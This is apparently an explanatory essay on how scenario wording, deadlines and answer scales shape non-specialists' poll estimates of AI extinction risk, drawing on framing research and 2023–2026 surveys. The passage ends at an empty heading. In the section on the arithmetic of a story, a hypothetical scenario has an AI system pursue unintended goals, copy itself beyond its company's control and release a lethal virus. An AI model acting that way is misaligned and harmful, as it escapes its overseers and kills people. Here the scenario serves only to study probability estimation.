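# How scenario framing affects non-specialists' probability estimates of AI risk

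## What it means to ask a non-specialist for the probability of an AI catastrophe

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who work on the subject often summarize their view as a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI brings about such an outcome. The term began as online shorthand among programmers and AI researchers, and newspapers adopted it in 2023, when several prominent computer scientists began to warn of the danger in public. Two people who quote a p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind (extinction for one, any irreversible disaster for the other) and different deadlines, and some give their number only on the assumption that somebody builds a superhuman system first. Published figures range from below 1% to above 95%.

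Survey researchers also put the question to non-specialists, meaning people with no professional knowledge of AI or forecasting. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults in June 2023 to learn how far they agreed with a recent one-sentence statement, signed by a group of AI scientists and executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Forecasting researchers have another reason. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that legislators and officials already argue as if the risk were large enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the probability they start from. His institute collected estimates from experts and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and then surveyed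 several hundred members of the public for comparison. Campaigners use polls because a high figure helps them persuade legislators that voters are on their side, and governments use them to learn which rules the public would accept.

Some of these users, such as campaigners, can work with a number that only shows that people are alarmed. An economist who multiplies the number by the cost of a catastrophe needs an actual probability, because 2% gives an expected cost 20,000 times higher than one in a million.

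### One event, one probability

Description invariance is the rule that two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. It holds because probability theory assigns numbers to sets of possibilities, regardless of the words used to describe them. The most basic law for such sets is what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the extension rule: if event A includes every possibility that event B includes, then P(A) ≥ P(B). For example, "humans are extinct by the end of 2100" and "no human being is alive on 1 January 2101" describe the same event. Each includes every possibility that the other includes, so the rule applies in both directions, and the two probabilities must be equal.

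The best-known violations concern choices. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* recounts an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read the results as survival figures (of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period), and another read the same results as mortality figures (10 die). The share who preferred radiation was 18% in the first group and 44% in the second. The effect was as strong among experienced physicians and business students trained in statistics as among clinic patients. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a different description of the same problem changes people's responses. Their earlier paper, *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), demonstrated such reversals for both real and hypothetical money and for questions about the loss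 of human lives.

This evidence concerns preferences, so it doesn't directly show that framing affects probability estimates. *Support Theory* (1994) presents a theory of subjective probability based on the finding that different descriptions of the same event can lead people to judge its likelihood differently. Estimates of AI risk also vary with how the question is presented. Members of the public surveyed by Karger's institute gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, but the same people gave one in 30 million after they had seen a list of known small probabilities.

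A gap between two published figures does not by itself show that anyone broke the rules of probability. If one pollster asks about extinction by 2100 and another asks about a "catastrophe" with no deadline, the second question covers more outcomes and should get a higher estimate. Differences like this may explain some of the wide spread among the 2025 and 2026 polls. Scenario framing is the choice of which path to an outcome a question describes, and in what words and detail. Its effects are hard to interpret because it can also change the event being estimated. A question about an engineered virus released by an AI system covers fewer possibilities than one about extinction from AI by any route, but it also gives respondents something to picture. The narrower scope should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, while the vivid detail may raise it.

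### Answers made on the spot

Most respondents probably don't already hold a number that they could simply report however the question was framed. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) makes the same argument about political opinions. When interviewers asked the same Americans twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. Chance alone would have produced about 30% agreement. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the share rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

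Zaller and Feldman concluded that most people hold a mix of partly conflicting "considerations", reasons that favour one side or the other. When asked a question, they recall a sample of these and build an answer from it. The sample contains too many of the considerations that the questionnaire or recent events have made easy to recall. On this account, a person who changes her answer between interviews has drawn a different sample, and she need not be lying, careless or without views on the matter.

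Some people have a firmer basis for their survey answers. *Capturing and Creating Public-Opinion in Survey-Research* describes two field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 American presidential elections. Respondents who had voted for one of the candidates in the primary did not base their voting intention on their earlier survey answers, while those who had not voted for these candidates appeared to construct theirs. On policy issues, everyone appeared to construct an opinion, even primary voters. Few members of the public have done anything about AI extinction comparable to voting in a primary, so most of them probably construct their probability estimates too. This is an inference from politics, but it is hard to see where a stored probability would have come from.

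People often get from a handful of ideas to a probability by using the availability heuristic. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) gave this name to judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. A driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that an accident is more likely, although the road ahead is no more dangerous than before. The shortcut usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to search by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

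Salience and the availability heuristic are easy to confuse. Salience is how prominent an idea is in a person's mind at a given moment. People use the availability heuristic when they infer something about the world from that prominence.

People cannot recall instances of an event that has never happened, so they tend to construct stories that lead from the present to the event. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people consider the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story occurs to them, and probable if many do or if one is especially compelling. Their example was a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war, which may make such a war seem more likely to viewers. They also cited a study by Kates of people who manage flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so most respondents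 have to draw their stories from films, headlines or the question itself. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that their remarks on unique events were speculative. Every experiment in their 1973 paper used tasks with countable answers, such as letters, paths through a diagram or word pairs, so separate experiments are needed to show how far the remarks hold for AI.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) offers a rival account of what respondents are doing. It accepts that people construct their answers but objects to treating the respondent as an automatic system. It describes a survey as a stiff, lopsided conversation in which respondents use their few permitted words both to describe what they think and to get something done. A person who answers "90%", for example, may want the government to act. Karger encountered a mild form of this problem when several respondents chose the lowest probability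 on whatever list they saw. He said they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. The two accounts are compatible, and both give reason to doubt that a survey percentage is a probability in the economist's sense.

### A probability, a word and a worry

Reports on public opinion about AI often treat three different measurements as one. A stated probability is a number, such as 15%. A verbal likelihood is a choice among phrases such as "not at all likely" and "very likely". A level of concern is how much the person says they worry.

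Two surveys that Rethink Priorities ran in the spring of 2023 suggest that some American adults call extinction from AI "not at all likely" while giving it a probability of 15% or more. In June, its researchers asked 2,407 people for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From the answers, they estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15% for American adults. The most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would give exactly zero. An earlier survey had offered verbal categories instead, and there an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". If about half of adults say 15% or more and 66% say "not at all likely", at least about 16% must belong to both groups, provided that opinion did not shift between the surveys and both samples understood the outcome in the same way.

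Karger recalled a podcast on which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Within a minute, she had expressed optimism and given a 15% chance of extinction, and a headline could have reported either.

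Readers also have trouble recovering the probability that a verbal expression is meant to convey. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested how well 1,202 people understood the intended meaning of probabilities that an expert body might issue. People who saw only words agreed less with the official meanings, and distinguished low from high probabilities less well, than people who saw numbers. The experiment tested people who read forecasts, whereas poll respondents produce them, but it gives little support for converting an answer such as "somewhat likely" into a percentage afterwards.

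Some people who give a numerical probability mean only that they don't know. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that survey respondents answer 50% suspiciously often, and that when asked to explain this answer, they are more likely than with other percentages to say that they have no idea or that no one can know. In a poll about an unlikely event, enough of these answers will raise the mean estimate even if nobody has become more afraid.

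How much people worry about AI is also separate from how probable they think a catastrophe is. In the June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about negative effects of AI in their daily lives, while 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These positions are compatible. A person may think a disaster improbable and still want someone to guard against it, or think it fairly probable and not worry about it. Polls on worry therefore cannot be used to confirm or refute polls on probability.

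### Why nobody can score the answer

Forecasters normally judge probability estimates once the outcome is known. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and averages the results over many forecasts; lower scores are better. This method does not work for extinction by 2100, because the deadline is decades away and nobody would be left to calculate the scores if extinction occurred. If it does not occur, a respondent who said 2% will score 0.0004 and one who said 15% will score 0.0225, but a single non-event is unsurprising under either forecast, so it is very weak evidence of which respondent judged better.

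Lay probabilities do have a respectable record in the surveys Bruine de Bruin and Carman review, which asked about events whose outcomes later became known. In a large American survey of health and retirement, people's estimates of their own chance of survival were, on average, very close to the life tables, and individual estimates predicted who survived. Teenagers' estimates predicted whether they would finish high school. In both cases, respondents knew something relevant about themselves, such as whether they smoked or how school was going, and could sum it up in a number. Members of the public have no such private knowledge of whether AI will destroy humanity, so the good record does not carry over to their estimates of that risk.

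Karger's institute tested whether near-term events could stand in for the distant one with 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and looked for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best question they found was expected to close the gap by about one percentage point. Karger has more hope for testing different ways of asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths by lightning, and then using the most accurate way for questions that nobody can check. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that a method that improves people's estimates of lightning deaths, for which there are records, also improves their estimates of something that has never happened.

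The remaining way to assess the answers is to compare them with one another. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1983 that, outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probability of an event; it only constrains how probabilities fit together. One test is therefore coherence. For example, nobody should rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. A second test is stability, whether the same person gives about the same answer to the same question some weeks later. This has to be measured person by person, because a poll's totals can stay the same while individual answers change. The third test is whether answers stay the same when the wording changes but the event does not. Passing all three tests does not make an answer right, since someone who says "zero" to everything passes easily. But a question that fails them yields figures that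 depend on the questioner's choices, and a reader can know this without knowing anything about the future of AI.

Zaller and Feldman report an account by the psychologists Tourangeau and Rasinski in which a respondent decides what the question is about, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a judgement, and fits the judgement to the answers on offer. The person who writes the question influences almost all of this process. She first defines the event, so that respondents agree on what they are judging, and then decides how much of a scenario to describe, which steers the search of memory. She chooses the answer scale. She also decides where the question goes among the other items, and so influences which thoughts are already fresh in respondents' minds. Finally, she checks the answers, ideally before anyone publishes a figure.

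## Fixing the outcome, the cause, the deadline and the judgement asked for

The event in a question about AI catastrophe has three parts: what happens, what causes it and by when. The question writer also chooses which judgement to ask for, such as how likely the event is or how much it concerns respondents. Many published polls leave at least one of these four open, so respondents fill it in themselves.

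By the extension rule, the probability should rise or stay the same if a pollster widens the outcome from extinction to any catastrophe, widens the cause from AI acting by itself to include people using AI, or sets a later deadline. How much it rises depends on what people believe and can only be learned from data.

### The outcome

Pollsters have asked Americans about human extinction, AI that could "destroy humanity" and threats to human survival. Extinction is the narrowest of these. If a plague engineered with AI killed all but a few thousand people, humans would not be extinct, but a respondent could reasonably say that AI had destroyed humanity. A threat to survival is broader than either, because a threat need not come true. None of these phrases clearly covers a permanent loss of human control in which everybody stays alive, although the definition of existential risk from AI includes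 it.

Answers differ greatly between outcomes even when the rest of the question stays the same. In October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked American adults about possible consequences of the growth of AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs being eliminated, 54% of greater economic inequality and 33% of human extinction. Respondents were evidently not just giving a general opinion of AI.

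In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That wording describes everyday dependence, such as a student who can no longer write an essay unaided, at least as naturally as it describes a takeover. The result therefore does not show that most Americans expect to lose control to machines.

Replacing a phrase with a synonym seems to matter less. Two earlier groups of researchers had asked about human extinction from any cause and got different results. In surveys in 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked Americans whether humans would "go extinct" within 50 years, and 11% to 18% put the chance at 50% or more. In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four countries whether humans would "be wiped out" within 100 years, and 24% put the chance that high. "Wiped out" sounds more violent, which might have explained the difference. In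 July 2018, another researcher tested this by asking 395 American online workers a question with one phrase or the other, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

This result is reassuring but weak. The 50-year answers had a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 16 points, so with roughly 200 people in each group the test could easily have missed a difference of three points. It also concerned extinction from any cause. "Wiped out by AI" suggests an attacker in a way that "wiped out by an asteroid" does not, so the two phrases might produce different estimates when AI is the subject. In Greenberg's surveys, two samples of more than 200 people each answered an identically worded question with medians of 1% and 0.00001%. A researcher who had changed a word between those samples would probably have attributed the difference to the wording.

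### The cause

If a terrorist group used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone, some respondents would hold AI responsible and others would blame the terrorists. If the question only mentions extinction "caused by AI", the second group will leave this scenario out of their estimates.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, asked American adults which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of those polled, 52% chose humans, 33% chose agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. A question only about AI acting by itself therefore excludes the source of harm that more than half of American adults find more worrying.

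Quinnipiac made people choose one cause even if they were very worried about both, so more than a third of Americans may be afraid of autonomous AI. CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked about both causes the same month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Many also believe that other countries could use AI in this way, according to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*. Human misuse ranks above autonomous AI in both polls, which makes that order more credible. But both pollsters asked about harm, and a person could think that human misuse is more likely to hurt people and that autonomous AI is more likely to kill everyone.

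Some questions combine human misuse of AI with harm that an AI system might cause on its own. The American advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a poll in September 2025 on whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous". The examples that follow in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) are the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. "Used" implies a human user, but an AI system might blackmail users without anyone's encouragement. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The word "could" also makes it easy to agree, since a person who thinks dangerous use is possible but improbable should still say yes.

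Respondents also need to know what the pollster means by "AI". *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a survey for Rethink Priorities, estimated that 48% of American adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found only 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Elsey and Moss suspected that this made people imagine something hostile. They did not insist on this explanation, as their own survey also had more answer options and a larger sample. They had expected the extra options to make more people choose a neutral answer, but far fewer did (19%, against 46% in Monmouth's poll).

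### The deadline

The clearest evidence on deadlines for AI extinction comes from the same Rethink Priorities survey. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. They estimated that 9% of adults considered it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. These levels are out of date, but the comparison is still informative because the outcome, the cause and the answer options stayed the same. Extending the deadline by 40 years raised the share who considered extinction at least moderately likely by about 13 percentage points.

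The 2018 survey on extinction from any cause shows the same pattern in percentages. The median estimate rose from 1% for 50 years to 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years, while the share who answered exactly zero fell from 34% to 20% and then to 7%, both consistent with the extension rule.

It is tempting to convert an estimate for one deadline into an estimate for another. If the chance of extinction in any given year is a constant h, the probability of extinction within T years is

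P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

On this formula, a 1% chance within 50 years implies about 2% within 100 years and just under 10% within 500. The medians from 2018 rise faster than that. The formula would therefore have misrepresented the respondents, who made no mistake if they expected the danger to grow. Assuming a constant yearly risk is especially hard to defend for AI, which changes from month to month, so a pollster who wants a figure for 2050 should ask about 2050.

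When a question has no deadline, respondents supply their own. A YouGov poll in spring 2023 set no deadline, and 44% of respondents called extinction caused by AI very or somewhat likely, twice the share that Elsey and Moss found when they asked about the next 50 years. Elsey and Moss pointed out that some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. That is plausible, but the two polls also used different wording ("somewhat likely" and "moderately likely") and different panels. Phrases such as "one day" and "eventually" don't solve the problem, because respondents will still think of different periods, such as their grandchildren's lifetimes or the year 3000.

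### The judgement

The YouGov poll had asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Elsey and Moss noted that a person might answer "very concerned" because they think the outcome is likely, because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely, or because the thought makes them anxious. So they asked about likelihood and worry in daily life in separate questions. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction was, so the worry was probably mostly about ordinary harms such as lost jobs.

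Questions about concern and likelihood can give similar totals, even though people can be concerned about things they think improbable. In the YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that it would. The totals do not show whether these were the same people.

Concern may also have little to do with the particular outcome in the question. Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The question about human survival thus drew only seven points less concern than one that named no outcome. The gap may partly reflect the six months between the polls, although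 the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed in that time. In both polls, many respondents may have been expressing a general unease about AI.

"Risk" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to mean the chance of something bad, and others use it to mean the chance combined with the severity. A respondent using the second sense might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk and a 5% chance of mass unemployment a low one. If many people reason this way, the 33% who told Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction include some who think extinction quite improbable.

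How important people consider a risk is yet another judgement. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine *The Argument*. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. Jain and his colleagues suggested that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. The title overstates the evidence, because a voter with only two choices may care about AI but put the cost of living and health care first. Still, the poll gives a reason to doubt that all of the 27% firmly believe what they said.

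Some pollsters ask people to compare AI with other dangers. When Elsey and Moss had respondents pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. This is compatible with the 22% who thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, since most of them could have thought nuclear war even more likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents pick up to three causes, and in August 2025, 16% chose robots or AI and 55% chose nuclear war. Because of this difference in format, the change from 4% to 16% can't be read as a fourfold rise in fear.

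A pollster can also ask what other people believe, which helps when respondents might be embarrassed by their own opinion. Elsey and Moss had people guess what share of the population thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, somewhat above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Elsey and Moss could not tell whether some respondents had understated their fears to avoid looking unhinged or people had overestimated how alarmed everyone else is.

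Finally, some figures cited in discussions of AI risk measure neither likelihood nor worry. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. A person can hold that view because of AI's effect on schools.

### Conditions attached to the question

Some questions ask what will happen under a stated condition, for example if AI development continues unimpeded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards".

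A probability of this kind is conditional, and it can be far from the unconditional one. Let H be the harm and S the existence of proper safeguards. Then

P(H) = P(H | no S) × P(no S) + P(H | S) × P(S).

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of harm at 40% without safeguards and 5% with them, and thinks there is a 30% chance that developers won't use them. Her overall probability is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.155, or 15.5%. A headline reporting her estimate as 40% would more than double it. The word "proper" is also a problem, because many people would take the harm itself as proof that the safeguards had not been proper. A respondent who reads it that way is agreeing with something close to a tautology.

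Leaving the condition out also makes answers harder to interpret. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump dismissed the warnings. Two respondents who agree about how dangerous the technology is may now give different probabilities because only one of them expects a slowdown. If a pollster is interested in the technology, she should state a condition and include it in the headline. If she wants a forecast, she should tell respondents to allow for whatever they expect companies and governments to do. To measure how a condition affects lay answers, she would have to ask one random half of a sample the question with the condition and the other half the same question without it.

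### Polls from 2025 and 2026 side by side

The most widely reported figure of September 2026 came from a poll of Americans that the London firm Public First conducted for the news organisation POLITICO. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The table compares this poll with the others. Quotation marks in the YouGov and Demand Progress rows mark the questionnaire's wording, and the other rows are based on accounts published by pollsters and news outlets.

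| Poll and dates | Respondents | Outcome and cause | Deadline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults from a probability-based panel | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | None | "High risk" | 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Future AI systems could threaten human survival | None | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned; the other options were "not so" and "not at all" | 73% |
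| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | AI models act on their own to harm people | None | Worried | "Most" |
| POLITICO and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, as in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online | Advanced AI destroys humanity | "Eventually" | Almost certain, significant risk or moderate risk; the rest saw very low or no risk, or gave no opinion | 63% |
| *The Argument*, 29 May–3 June 2026, as in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | None | Likely | 27% |
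| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Advanced AI, without proper safeguards, causes significant harm to humanity | None | Very likely | Half |
| Demand Progress, 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 US adults, online | AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" | "In the next few years" | Yes; the other options were "no" and "unsure" | 63% |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens, online | "Robots / artificial intelligence" among the causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | None | Chosen as one of up to three causes | 16% |

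News outlets also reported a figure of 53% from an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll. Readers cannot tell from that number alone what outcome, deadline or judgement it refers to, so they cannot compare it with anything in the table.

The shares run from 16% to 73%. Sampling error cannot explain this range, since the margins that ABC News and POLITICO's pollster published are about two points. Answers to the same question varied less between countries. Public First also put POLITICO's question to people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, and 22% to 33% saw very little risk or none. The share who saw at least a moderate risk therefore differed by at most ten points across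 the six countries, compared with more than forty points among Americans who answered different questions within a few months of one another.

Part of the spread comes from which answers headline writers choose to combine. POLITICO's 63% includes people who saw a "moderate" risk. Without them, it would have been 37%, close to the 33% Ipsos found a month later. The apparent difference between the parties also depends on this cut-off. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, while 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk.

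Equal figures can mislead as much as unequal ones when the survey questions differ. Demand Progress and POLITICO both reported 63%, a year apart. The first figure is the share of people who think somebody could use AI dangerously in the next few years, and the second is the share who see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Plotting both on one line would make opinion look stable, but the figures can't show whether it was.

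Quinnipiac's 73% and *The Argument*'s 27% both come from questions about the end of humanity, yet they lie 46 points apart. Quinnipiac measured concern, and *The Argument* measured likelihood. Quinnipiac's outcome was a possible threat to survival, whereas *The Argument* asked about extinction itself. One sample consisted of adults and the other of registered voters. Warnings about rogue AI agents had also been in the news shortly before Quinnipiac published its results. If each difference made its own contribution, the gap would be

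46 = d(judgement) + d(outcome) + d(sample) + d(date),

plus anything else that changed and any effect that two changes have only in combination. This is one equation with at least four unknowns. A reader can make it balance by giving all 46 points to the word "concerned", or by giving 60 points to that word and a negative number to something else. My guess would be no better than anyone's, and the same goes for a pollster who is sure which word did it.

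A pollster could measure the effects of the outcome and the judgement separately by randomly assigning 2,000 people to four versions of the question. The versions would combine two outcomes (extinction, or a threat to survival) with two judgements (how likely, or how concerned), and all four would use matching answer options. She would test each change by comparing 1,000 people with another 1,000. The margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect a quarter the size of the gap. The margin would be twice as wide for estimating how much one change alters the effect of the other.

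### A fully specified question

A question that settles every choice might look like this:

> What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 31 December 2100?
>
> "Human extinction" means that no human being is left alive anywhere. Count AI as the cause if humans would not have died out without it, whether AI systems acted on their own or people used them. Do not assume that companies and governments will speed up, slow down or stop the development of AI. Take into account whatever you expect them to do.
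>
> Probability: ____ %

Setting the deadline at 2100 lets pollsters compare their results with the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities and the estimates that Karger's institute collected. The test for the cause is deliberately broad. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm would count if it killed everyone, and so would the terrorists' virus. A pollster who only wants to know about AI systems acting on their own can delete the reference to people, and should then expect estimates to be the same or lower.

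The definitions make the question longer, and some respondents will skip them. A pollster can put the first sentence on its own line, as above, so that hurried readers at least learn the outcome, the cause and the date. Loss of human control needs a separate question with its own definition, because a respondent who is almost certain that machines will rule over living humans could correctly answer 0% to this question.

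## How much detail to put in the scenario

The question with the 2100 deadline specifies an outcome, a cause and a date, but not how AI would cause extinction. A pollster can leave that open, list ways it might happen, or tell one of them as a story. By the extension rule, a list that ends with "or in any other way" should get the same probability as the question without details, and a story's probability should be no higher. In experiments, people have often given both higher estimates than the question without details.

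### The arithmetic of a story

Suppose the pollster describes the following path. A company builds an AI system that does research better than its own staff. The system pursues goals that nobody intended. It copies itself to computers outside the company's control, gains the use of a laboratory that can make viruses, and releases one that kills everyone. The story comes true only if all five steps happen, so its probability is

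P(story) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If a respondent puts every factor at 60%, the story has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. A sixth step at 60% would bring it down to 4.7%. To make the five-step story as likely as not, she would have to put each step at about 87%.

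People who judge the story by how convincing its steps are will miss how unlikely the whole story is, because each step is more likely than not. The 7.8% is the probability of a single path, not of extinction from AI by any path, and many unlikely paths can together be more probable than one persuasive story. Ten independent paths at 1% each, for instance, give a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) that at least one occurs. Tversky and Kahneman warned that relying on scenarios favours an outcome reached by a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

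### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed event more probable than a broader event that contains it. It is named after the conjunction rule, which is that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). This rule is a special case of the extension rule.

Detail can make a category easier to search. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students had a minute to write down seven-letter words of a given kind. They produced an average of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students guessed how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain. Their median guesses were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for the broader category.

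Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem is about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the problem described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided this error. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students had judged by representativeness, meaning how well each option fit their mental picture of Linda.

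People who knew the subject also made this error. In the same paper, 103 hospital physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a given patient was to have them. On average, 91% of them ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone.

A question about AI has no equivalent of Linda's personality, but it can describe causes, which can lead to the same error. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the person over 55 was an unrelated man, Mr G. The causal link between age and heart attacks evidently produced many of the errors.

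A motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things he might have done. Of those who saw "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above drug addiction, compared with 50% of those whose version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In this and similar problems, a motive tended to raise the estimate if it was a reasonable explanation for the event, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted. An engineered virus might meet all three conditions for a respondent who had pictured an AI catastrophe as an army of robots.

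The experiments most similar to a question about AI concerned future events. In April 1982, half of 245 students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The geometric means of their estimates (averages suited to numbers that differ by large factors) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

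Professional forecasters made a larger error. That July, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of its estimates was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and its mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The difference was smaller for a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the means were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that a fall in consumption already makes people think of rising prices, so mentioning them adds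 little. If so, a scenario should affect estimates most among people who haven't already imagined one, which probably describes most non-specialists asked about AI.

The two psychologists also explained why adding a cause to a scenario can raise people's estimates. People more naturally judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. The forecasters may have thought that an invasion of Poland would quite probably lead to a break in relations, and then anchored their answer on that high probability. Similarly, a respondent who reads about an AI system releasing a deadly virus may mostly consider whether the virus would kill everyone, and not whether any system would ever release one.

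Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged designing their problems to produce conjunction errors. Their percentages therefore show that such errors occur, even among experts, but not how often an ordinary poll question would produce them.

### Did people misread the question?

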